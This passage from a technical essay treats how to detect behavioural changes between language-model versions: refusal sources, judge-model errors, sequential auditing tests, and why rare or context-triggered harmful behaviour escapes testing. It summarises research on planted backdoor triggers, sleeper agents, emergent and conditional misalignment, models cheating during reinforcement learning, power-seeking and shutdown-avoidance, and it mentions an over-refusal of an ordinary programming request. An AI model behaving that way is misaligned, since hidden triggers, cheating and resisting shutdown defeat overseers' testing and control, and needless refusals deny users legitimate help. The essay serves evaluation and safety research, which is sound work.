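The measured refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Weidener and colleagues used five labels: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-responsive. Across the 19 models they tested, direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of responses. Adding non-responsive and partially compliant responses raised the figure to 47.3%. On dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused directly 6.4% of the time, but 64.3% of its responses were partial answers with explicit caveats. If an update turned those partial answers into full ones, a tester who counted only refusals would measure no change.

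### Where a refusal comes from

Jordan distinguishes three sources of refusals. An input classifier can stop a request before or during generation, the model can write a refusal itself, and an output filter can block a finished response. API stop reasons and error codes often identify the source.

On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that look unsafe, an input classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier accounted for 73.7% of the refusals. Across all 7,664 prompts, the classifier blocked 794 and the model refused 790. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no input blocks.

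A developer can change the refusal rate considerably by adjusting a classifier, without updating the weights. This may have happened between Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy, which suggests that the refusals follow a few standard templates. They attribute the refusal rates to Anthropic's service as a whole because they cannot separate the model from its filters.

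Counting only the refusals that a model writes can also mislead, because a classifier may block other requests. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, Opus 5 wrote refusals to 80.8% of prompts and Haiku 4.5 to 97.8%. The classifier blocked another 16.3% of the requests to Opus 5, for a combined rate of 97.1%. It is unclear from these data whether Opus 5 would have refused the blocked requests itself.

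The most useful report gives the change in refusal rate separately for each source of refusals. If a new classifier blocks dangerous requests that the updated model would now answer, the combined rate stays the same, but anyone who gets past the classifier will reach a model that answers those requests. A developer can check for this by running the same prompts with the filters off, but an outside tester usually cannot.

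### How judge scores work

Sorting responses into refusals and answers misses many behaviours, such as how harmful, flattering or misleading a response is. To measure these, the tester uses a judge, usually another language model or a trained classifier. The judge receives the prompt, the response and a rubric that defines each possible label or score. Jordan's rubric, for example, has four labels: complied, partial, refused and clarify. Under this rubric, the judge must assess the content rather than the framing, so dangerous material still counts as compliance if the response calls it "educational".

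For numerical scores, the tester subtracts the old version's score from the new version's on each prompt and averages the differences. As with refusals, pairing removes the variation between prompts. Suppose scores on a five-point scale have a variance of 1 between prompts and a further 0.25 from random sampling and judge noise. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 0.11 points if the tester uses different prompts for each version and 0.05 with the same prompts. An average change of 0.15 would be distinguishable from noise only in the paired comparison. These figures hold only if the update affects all prompts equally. If it affects some much more than others, the paired standard error is larger, and adding new prompts reduces it more than repeating the same ones.

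Versions that behave differently can also have the same average score. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had people rate responses from four models and their successors to 726 adversarial prompts, from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). Refusals received a 1. On this scale, a version that refuses 80% of prompts and averages 2 on the rest would have a mean score of 1.2, as would a version that refuses 50% and averages 1.4 on the rest. The second version answers far more of the prompts, but its answers are less harmful on average. Reporting the refusal rate separately from the average score of the other responses distinguishes the two cases.

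### Errors that create a false delta

If a judge mislabels 3% of responses at random, about 12 of 200 prompts will appear to flip even if both responses to each prompt deserve the same label. To include these errors in the noise floor, the tester should have the judge label both runs of the old version.

If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for both model versions, the measured change in the harmful response rate is smaller than the true change. When the judge correctly flags a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the measured change is (s − f) times the true change. With s at 90% and f at 2%, a true rise of 10 percentage points is measured as 8.8.

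For rare behaviours, even a small f is a serious problem. In Kaplan's example, misaligned answers rise from 0.4% to 0.9%. The same judge would flag 2.35% of the old responses and 2.79% of the new ones, and 85% of the flags on the old version would be false. If f rose by half a percentage point, it would create an equally large delta with no change in the model's behaviour.

An update can cause such an increase by changing the style of the responses. Suppose both versions give harmful answers to 10% of prompts, but the new version uses more technical language, so the judge wrongly flags 6% of its harmless answers instead of 2%. The measured rate rises from 10.8% to 14.4%. If people label samples from both versions, the tester can estimate s and f for each and recover the true rate:

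true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

The formula gives 10% for both versions, but the estimates have to be precise. With 200 human-labelled harmless responses from each version, the difference between 2% and 6% would be only about twice its standard error.

### How reliable judges are

In Jordan's main experiment, two judges from different developers agreed on 96.8% to 99.7% of responses, depending on the model that wrote them. On prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, agreement fell to between 85.0% and 94.1%. Judges are therefore least reliable on these borderline prompts, which are also the most likely to flip between refusal and answer after an update.

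High agreement can also be partly chance. If each judge labels 95% of responses as refusals, they will agree on 90.5% even if they choose at random which ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On 36 borderline responses from GPT-5.6 sol, Jordan's judges agreed 86.1% of the time, but kappa was only 0.21.

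Two judges can agree and still be wrong, so Jordan labelled 100 responses without seeing their verdicts, choosing mostly cases where errors seemed likely. The judges had agreed with each other on 89 of these, and Jordan gave the same verdict on 81 of those (91.0%). In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges had counted a response as declining and Jordan read it as compliance. The judges' errors therefore leaned towards overcounting refusals, although a single annotator's labels are not a perfect standard.

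The three judges in RefusalBench disagreed mainly about details. Each gave a different label to 257 (2.0%) of the 12,684 responses in the main comparison, but the majority label was some form of refusal or non-response in all but one of these cases. A score that distinguishes direct from indirect refusals would have been less reliable than the simple refusal rate.

Discarding the responses on which judges disagree can bias the comparison if one version produces more borderline responses. Jordan instead counted disputed responses as non-compliance, then relabelled them in whichever way most weakened the result. The conclusion held for most models. For Gemini 3 Flash, where judges disagreed on 20% to 29% of responses, the difference in compliance between two experimental conditions could have been anywhere from −27 to +18 points, depending on how the disputed responses were labelled. A tester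 can apply the same check to two versions of a model.

### When the judge changes

A judge served through an API can be updated, just as a hosted embedding model can. Suppose the old responses averaged 1.40 for harm at release, and six months later the new version's responses average 1.65. The tester has the current judge rescore the stored old responses, and they average 1.62. The change in the judge accounts for 0.22 of the 0.25 rise, and the change in the model accounts for 0.03.

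In general,

apparent change = (new responses, new judge − old responses, new judge) + (old responses, new judge − old responses, old judge)

The first bracketed term measures the change in the model, and the second measures the change in the judge. As with embeddings, the tester can separate the two only by keeping the text of the old responses.

Testers can avoid most of this drift by downloading an open-weight judge and keeping its weights, rubric, settings and serving software fixed. Hosted judges offer less control. Of the three models Jordan used as judges, only GPT-5 mini had a version name tied to a fixed snapshot. All of Jordan's data came from August 2026, so the judges had little time to drift, but drift could affect a later comparison with the same judges. Letting a model judge its own responses is also risky, because one update may alter both the responses and the standard for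 rating them. Weidener and colleagues excluded judges from any organisation whose models they were testing.

A frozen judge can still score a new style of response incorrectly, so people need to check samples from each version. These raters should not know which version produced a response, and the same people should rate both versions because human standards also vary. Ford and colleagues used 17 annotators for the first generation of models and 12 for the second. Their statistical model allowed for differences between annotators, but having the second group re-rate some of the old responses would have tested directly whether standards had shifted.

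### Behavioural shift auditing

A tester who checks the p-value after every few prompts, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, will raise more false alarms than the limit allows. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a test that the tester can stop at any time. It treats evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets that the two versions score differently:

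1. Send a new prompt to both versions and score each response for the behaviour from 0 to 1.
2. Feed both scores to a small neural network, φ, trained only on earlier pairs. It converts each score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than 1/2.
3. Multiply the gambler's wealth, which starts at 1, by 1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score).
4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, where α is the chosen false-positive rate, report a change. Otherwise, retrain the network on all pairs so far and continue.

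With α at 0.05, the wealth has to reach 20. Suppose a harmful response scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0, and the network has learned to output −0.2 for harmful responses and +0.2 for harmless ones. If only the new response is harmful, the wealth is multiplied by 1.4. If only the old one is harmful, it is multiplied by 0.6. If both have the same score, the wealth does not change.

If the new version alone gives a harmful response on 14% of prompts and the old version alone on 2%, the logarithm of the wealth rises by an average of 0.14 ln 1.4 + 0.02 ln 0.6 = 0.037 per prompt. Since ln 20 is 3.0, the wealth reaches 20 after about 81 prompts, plus however many it takes the network to learn the pattern.

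If the versions are identical, the 1.4 and 0.6 factors are equally likely, and the average factor is 1. Each factor is therefore an e-value, like those in Stability Monitor, and no betting strategy can make the expected wealth grow. A gambler who stops on reaching 20 has an expected final wealth of at most 1, so the probability p of ever reaching 20 satisfies 20p ≤ 1. This is Ville's inequality, and it limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% however often the tester checks the results.

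### Allowing for small changes

To avoid flagging trivial differences, Richter and colleagues add a tolerance, ε, by dividing each factor by exp(ε). They define the distance between two versions as the largest difference in average φ that any permitted network could produce. If that distance is no more than ε, each factor averages at most 1 + ε before the division. Because 1 + ε never exceeds exp(ε), the expected wealth still cannot grow and the limit on false alarms holds.

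In the example, the distance is 0.4 × (14% − 2%) = 0.048. A tolerance of 0.01 raises the average number of prompts from 81 to about 111. With a tolerance of 0.05, the change counts as acceptable. A tolerance of 0.04 is smaller than the true distance, but the logarithm of the wealth would still fall by about 0.003 per prompt, so the test would usually miss the change. The method guarantees few false alarms for changes within the tolerance, but it may miss changes only slightly beyond it. The distance also depends on the network and on q, so a tolerance of 0.01 does not mean one percentage point of harmful responses. Anyone setting a tolerance for a release decision must separately judge how much change is acceptable.

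The network receives only the scores, not the prompts. If a model becomes more harmful on one topic and less harmful on another by the same amount, the overall distribution of scores stays the same and the wealth does not grow. A tester needs a separate test for each stratum of prompts to detect these changes.

### Toxicity and translation experiments

Richter and colleagues first tested the method with no tolerance. They fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral to remove their safety training, and saved ten checkpoints of each. The models continued prompts known to elicit toxic text, and Perspective API, a hosted classifier, scored the continuations. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, the method detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes.

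To check for false alarms, they compared each original model with itself in 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. The false-positive rate stayed below 5%, or at most one false alarm in 24 runs. Twenty-four runs are too few to establish a 5% rate on their own, but the result is consistent with the mathematical guarantee.

Richter and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks that were not meant to make it toxic, and toxicity rose in every case. The most toxic model, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a version of Llama that other developers had deliberately trained to refuse less. The lowest tolerance was set at 0.0038, the distance between the original Llama and the same model with different sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test detected all five models in every run of 4,000 prompts. It detected a model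 less often as the tolerance approached that model's true distance from the original.

At two tolerance values that should have covered the change in one model, the test raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, at least three false alarms would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The true distance was also only estimated, so this result does not contradict the guarantee.

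In the translation experiment, Richter and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, which compares the wording of a translation with a reference. They set the tolerance at 0.0072, the estimated distance between Llama 3 with a simple prompt and with worked examples added. The examples had raised its average BLEU score from 0.168 to 0.177. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297. The test detected the difference after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs. This was an easy case because the two models differed greatly in quality, so the result gives little indication of how quickly the test would detect a modest decline after an update.

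Both experiments used behaviours that software can score from a single response. Richter and colleagues point out that deception and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) may be hard to score from a prompt and response alone. If the score were invalid, the limit on false alarms would still hold, but an alarm would be evidence that the score had changed, not necessarily that the behaviour had.

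## Why rare and context-triggered behaviours are missed

Comparing two versions of a model uses only a sample of each version's responses to the prompts the tester chose. A new harmful behaviour can go unnoticed because no prompt triggers it, because an average over many prompts hides it, or because it is rare on every prompt.

### No prompt contains the trigger

Context-triggered behaviour appears only when the input has some particular feature, such as a topic, a format or a phrase. Suppose an update makes a model give harmful answers to 1 in 10,000 of its users' prompts and changes nothing else. If a tester picks n of those users' prompts at random, the probability that none of them triggers the behaviour is

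(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

Suppose an update makes a model give harmful answers to 1 in 10,000 requests. A service with a million requests a day would give about 100 harmful answers daily, but a tester using 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time. The tester would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers it. In general, the number needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by the share of prompts that trigger the behaviour, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

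The tester needs even more prompts if the trigger works only some of the time. If 5% of responses to triggering prompts are harmful, the tester needs about 600,000 prompts, with one response each, to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful response.

Sending the same 1,000 prompts 30 times also produces 30,000 responses, but the chance of missing the trigger stays at 90%. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested repetition on six open models they had fine-tuned to produce malicious text when a prompt contained certain words. Repeating 20 ordinary prompts exposed the behaviour in only 1 of 120 combinations of prompt and model. Feeding each response back as the next prompt, so that the input kept changing, exposed it in 19% of the combinations. The study is small, but it illustrates why more responses cannot replace more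 varied prompts.

A fixed reference prompt set that lacks the trigger will miss the behaviour after every later update. Thirty fresh samples of 1,000 prompts each would together have a 95% chance of including the trigger, but the tester would have to run the old version on each new sample because there would be no stored responses to compare against.

Some triggers never occur in ordinary use. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. A sequence of nine Latin tokens makes the model switch from English to French. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁵ possible nine-token sequences, so a random sample of prompts almost certainly wouldn't include the right one.

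### One prompt among many

Suppose that one of the tester's 1,000 prompts does trigger the behaviour, and that KL(new‖old) on that prompt is 20 nats. This would happen if the new version always gave a response that the old version gave about twice in a billion attempts. If the other 999 prompts show no change, the mean divergence is 20/1,000, or 0.02 nats per response.

Averaging dilutes text-based distances and judge scores in the same way. If the harm score on that prompt rises from 0 to 1, the average over the whole set rises by 0.001.

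### Rare on every prompt

The third possibility requires no trigger. Suppose the probability of a harmful response rises from one in a million to one in a thousand on every prompt, and all other responses become slightly less likely in proportion. Then

KL(new‖old) = 0.001 ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.999999) = 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.006 nats

In the other direction, the divergence is only 0.001 nats, even though harmful responses have become a thousand times more common. A service with a million requests a day would go from about one harmful response a day to about 1,000.

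A tester who collects 1,000 responses from the new version has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The plain log-ratio estimate is then about −0.001, as if nothing had changed. Even if the tester measured the divergence exactly, at 0.006 nats, Pinsker's inequality would only limit the change in any behaviour's rate to about 5.4 percentage points, which is 54 times the actual rise.

### Comparison with noise and harmless changes

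These divergences are small compared with those that harmless changes can cause. Suppose an update makes the model begin half of its responses with "Sure", up from 10%, and changes nothing else. KL(new‖old) is then

0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.511 nats

Rounding can matter too. If it makes each logit vary independently by about 0.01 between runs, the divergence is at most about 0.01²/2, or 0.00005 nats per token. Over a 500-token response, that adds up to at most about 0.025 nats.

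| Invented example | KL(new‖old) per response, in nats |
|---|---|
| "Sure" opens 50% of responses instead of 10% | 0.511 |
| Rounding noise over 500 tokens | up to 0.025 |
| One triggering prompt in 1,000, with a divergence of 20 nats | 0.020 |
| Harmful responses rise from one in a million to one in a thousand | 0.006 |
| A triggered behaviour that no prompt elicits | 0 |

A tester who ranked these updates by mean divergence would investigate the new opening word first. The exact values depend on the assumptions, and less rounding noise would lower the noise floor. But a lower floor would not help if the update also changed the model's style, because the style change would still account for nearly all of the measured divergence.

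### What maxima and quantiles recover

Reporting the largest divergence on any single prompt solves the dilution problem, because a divergence of 20 nats on one prompt stands out when the average is 0.5. To judge whether a maximum is suspicious, the tester needs to know how large the maximum is after harmless updates. If the divergence from a harmless update is exponentially distributed across prompts with a mean of 0.5 nats, the largest of 1,000 values will average about 3.7 nats, so a triggering prompt with a divergence of 3 nats would not stand out. Adding prompts also raises the average maximum, to about 4.9 nats for 10,000 prompts, so maxima from prompt sets of different sizes are not comparable.

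Quantiles are less sensitive to noise in a single value, but this also means they can miss a change that appears on only one prompt. With 1,000 prompts, ten divergence values lie above the 99th percentile, so one triggering prompt would barely affect it. If 2% of the prompts contained the trigger, the 99th percentile would rise sharply.

The tester should take the maximum of KL(new‖old) across prompts, because it is more sensitive to new behaviour than KL(old‖new). If a triggering prompt makes the new version give a harmful response half the time, and the old version would have given it once in a billion attempts, KL(new‖old) is 9.7 nats and KL(old‖new) is only 0.7. A developer who kept only the old responses would have to rely on KL(old‖new), and could miss this prompt even when looking at the maximum.

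Without log probabilities, testing each prompt separately takes more responses. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% over 1,000 prompts, the tester can count a prompt as changed only if its p-value is below 0.00005. With five responses per prompt from each version, a permutation test cannot give a p-value below 2/252, or about 0.008. The tester needs at least nine per prompt from each version, which lowers the minimum to about 0.00004. That takes at least 18,000 responses for the 1,000 prompts.

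Taking the maximum divergence across prompts does not help with the other two problems. If no prompt contains the trigger, there is no large divergence to find. If the behaviour is equally rare on every prompt, the largest divergence it causes is no greater than the mean.

### Conditional behaviour in trained models

Researchers have trained many models whose harmful behaviour depends on context. In an early example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave maliciously when a trigger was present. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. After safety training, an evaluation without the trigger could therefore miss malicious behaviour that remained.

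*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a similar model. Without its trigger, 6.33% of its answers were misaligned, close to the usual rate for the original model. When the user's message began with the trigger, a particular marker, the model gave detailed harmful answers despite its safety training. An automated auditor identified the trigger with the help of the training data, where the marker appeared in about half of the 12,000 examples. A customer comparing the model's outputs before and after the update would not have had that data.

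Models can also acquire triggers that nobody planned. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Models they fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that resembled coding tasks.

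Dubiński and colleagues tested three ways of preventing this: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seemed acceptable. All three reduced misalignment on standard questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The researchers then added cues that resembled the bad training examples. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, averaged over eight questions except in the first row, which covers three individual questions.

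| Model and training | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% ordinary recipes | Question mentions fishing, seafood or the sea | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | System prompt asks for the answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | The same | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | The same | near 0% | 0.41% |
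| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Prompt describes a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

The effect was not universal, as GPT-4o barely reacted to the teaching cue, with a rate of 0.3%. The experiments also used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, which Dubiński and colleagues call a toy setting. But the results show that a model can give almost no misaligned answers to standard questions and many when a seemingly irrelevant detail changes. Detecting the behaviour at the 0.41% rate involves two of the problems described above, because the tester would need both the right cue and enough responses. Even with the cue, 100 responses would contain no misaligned answer about two-thirds of the time.

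A trigger can be hard to guess even for someone who knows the training data. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the original one. Some also did so when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has similar words but the opposite meaning. These tests also kept the unusual answer format from the training examples, and Dubiński and colleagues found no unusual behaviour without it. If a behaviour requires two independent features that each occur in 1 prompt in 1,000, only one prompt in a million will trigger it.

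A more realistic case comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose models learned to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on evaluations where the model acted as an agent. A reference prompt set of only chat questions would have missed this difference.

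Commercial models also react to incidental features of prompts, as Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Chunky Post-Training*. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that contained financial terms such as "invoice" and "voucher". Murray and colleagues attribute such mistakes to accidental patterns in training data, which developers assemble from separate collections. If one collection pairs a phrasing with a behaviour, the model may learn to produce that behaviour in response to the phrasing.

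Murray and colleagues found these failures with an automated search across Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, so their failure rates do not indicate how often ordinary users encounter the failures. However, when they rephrased each prompt 20 times and sampled each version 100 times, most types of failure still occurred in tens of percent of responses. Most of these mistakes are annoying rather than dangerous, but they show that ordinary training can produce context-triggered behaviour without a planted trigger.

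### Whether a sensitive test would detect the training anyway

A tester may not need to guess the trigger, because training a model to respond to one usually changes other outputs as well. If there are many of these small changes, a test can detect them without triggering the new behaviour. First-token and string-kernel tests can detect fine-tuning even when their prompts are unrelated to the training data.

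Good evidence for such side effects inside models comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which covers 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers compared each model's internal activations with the original's on the first five tokens of random web texts. The differences often revealed the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. An automated investigator given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models.

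But most of the 33 models were trained on harmless material, such as false facts about baking cakes or hints for a word-guessing game, and this training left traces too. Detecting a trace therefore shows that someone fine-tuned the model, not that the model has a dangerous trigger. The traces also mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. Several of the conditionally misaligned models in Dubiński and colleagues' study were also trained on mixed data, but the two studies used different models and mixtures, so it is unclear how visible their traces would be.

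If the test flags nearly every update, an alarm is only weak evidence that an update introduced a triggered behaviour. Suppose 1 in 100 updates introduces one, and the test flags all of these but also 95% of the rest. An alarm then raises the probability of a triggered behaviour from 1% to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95), or about 1.05%.

To do better, the tester has to compare the update with similar, harmless updates. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, encountered this problem when analysing weight changes in small models. Khilar ranked every token by how strongly the changes affected it. The rankings for two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the signal was common to fine-tuning in general. The ranking became useful for finding triggers only after Khilar subtracted what was normal for several harmless fine-tunes of the same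 model. A tester who uses output divergence could build a similar baseline from past updates. However, an update that adds a triggered behaviour would exceed this baseline only if it altered ordinary responses more than harmless training does, and there is no general reason to expect that.

Even full access to the weights does not guarantee detection. Khilar summarises mathematical proofs that no efficient method can detect certain backdoors in certain kinds of network. These proofs assume that an adversary constructs the weights directly, so they may not apply to behaviour that a model learns from examples.

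The argument for sensitive tests is much stronger when the model should not have changed. If a provider says it has only replaced some hardware, but the responses shift far more than they did after earlier replacements, that is a good reason to investigate.

### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

When harmful responses are too rare to appear in a test, their probability may still be measurable and may rise in a predictable way as the number of prompts grows. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to forecast what a small test would miss:

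1. For each test prompt, estimate p, the probability that a response shows the behaviour. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher when p is higher.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

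The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, whose tail is nearly straight when plotted this way.

In a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so making the share ten times smaller multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. If the pattern continues, −ln p is 6.1 for the top 0.01% and 4.1 for the top 0.001%. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore e⁻⁴·¹, or about 1.7%, even if no tested prompt came close to that probability.

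Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

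Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from log probabilities but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

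Jones and colleagues also applied the method to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using up to 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that the answers may not reflect how the model would act in an open-ended task.

Each of these forecasts covers a single version. A tester could forecast the old and new versions separately from the same prompts and compare the results, but errors as large as those for the dangerous substances could hide a substantial change. Part of the error might cancel in the comparison, though showing this would require a separate experiment.

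### Estimating rare outputs for a single prompt

The forecasts require elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure when they are low. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with 313 harmful requests. At temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with a few samples per request, but less safe after 1,000.

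These figures are very sensitive to errors by the judge model that labelled the responses. Wrongly flagging 2 in 100,000 harmless responses would alone produce Olmo's 17.9%, and wrongly flagging 1 in 7,400 would produce Llama's 74.0%. Angell and colleagues list judge errors as a limitation. Checking the flagged responses by hand would help catch these errors.

To estimate low probabilities with fewer samples, they use importance sampling. They create a version of the model that gives harmful responses much more often, sample from it, and correct for the difference. If P is the model of interest and Q is the altered version, the estimate is the average of

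h(y) P(y) / Q(y)

over responses y from Q, where h(y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose P gives a certain harmful response with probability 0.0001 and Q gives it with probability 0.1. Among 500 responses from Q, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as 0.001. Their total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001. If the tester had taken the 500 samples from P, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no harmful response at all.

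This method matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. It requires the model's weights and depends on Q covering every way P can fail. If P had a second, equally likely harmful response that Q almost never gave, the estimate would usually be half the true value, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extended the range to much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They train the altered version by adjusting its weights, so they need no initial examples of the rare event. They tested more than 300 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. To verify such low probabilities, they chose events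 they could check independently, such as whether certain tokens appear in the output. Harmful behaviour is harder to define and check, so the gain may be different there.

Two other methods avoid building an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model but repeatedly shift the sampling towards partial responses that seem likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics, and describes the field as still at an early stage. Yang and colleagues tested this second method on events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, and it never produced any of them.

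Absolute error can also hide large mistakes in estimates of small probabilities. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵ and the estimate is 10⁻⁹, the absolute error is only about 0.00001, but the estimate is too low by a factor of 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring rules designed for such small probabilities. Yang and colleagues instead report how many orders of magnitude the estimate is off in 95% of repeated runs.

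### Prompts that do not represent deployment

An accurate estimate for one prompt may reveal little about a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around the tested model's safety training. For one request, Phi-4's probability of a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A tester who measured this probability precisely for the original wording, before and after an update, would still not know how the model responds to other wordings.

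Measuring many prompts helps if they resemble those in deployment. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst case among the other 70%. Their description suggests that they split the rewordings at random, in which case nearly every request had versions in both groups. Predicting the worst case for a new topic or format would be harder.

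Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not test what happens when the distributions differ. If a behaviour appears only in questions about fishing and the test contains only questions on general subjects, the forecast will miss the behaviour, however many more general questions the tester adds.

Even a representative sample may not be enough if a behaviour appears only when an exact trigger is present. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 gives a harmful response half the time, and the others have very low elicitation probabilities. A sample of 1,000 prompts will usually miss the harmful ones. If the top 1% of the other prompts have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁷, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 0.0004%, although about ten of them have a probability of 50%.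 The method works better when similar prompts partly activate the behaviour, because the highest probabilities in the sample then rise towards those of the worst prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found some triggers that work this way, but a trigger that requires an exact phrase does not raise the probabilities for similar prompts.

Jones and colleagues suggest drawing representative prompts from past user traffic, the most obvious source. They also point out that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model, and that people may put models to new uses as capabilities grow. Prompts collected from users of the old version may therefore not represent how people will use the new one.

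## Searching for differences that no preset score covers

A divergence score shows how much two versions differ but not in what way, and refusal rates and judge scores cover only preset behaviours. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) similarly argues that safety benchmarks, because people write them, test only for risks that people have already thought of. Model diffing methods compare two models and report what changed, as lists of words, written descriptions or examples. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that such a comparison could have flagged GPT-4o's excessive flattery before it reached the public.

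### Diff Mining

An update's training can leave traces in the logits that a model computes on unrelated text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, collect these traces as follows:

1. Take the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 random web documents.
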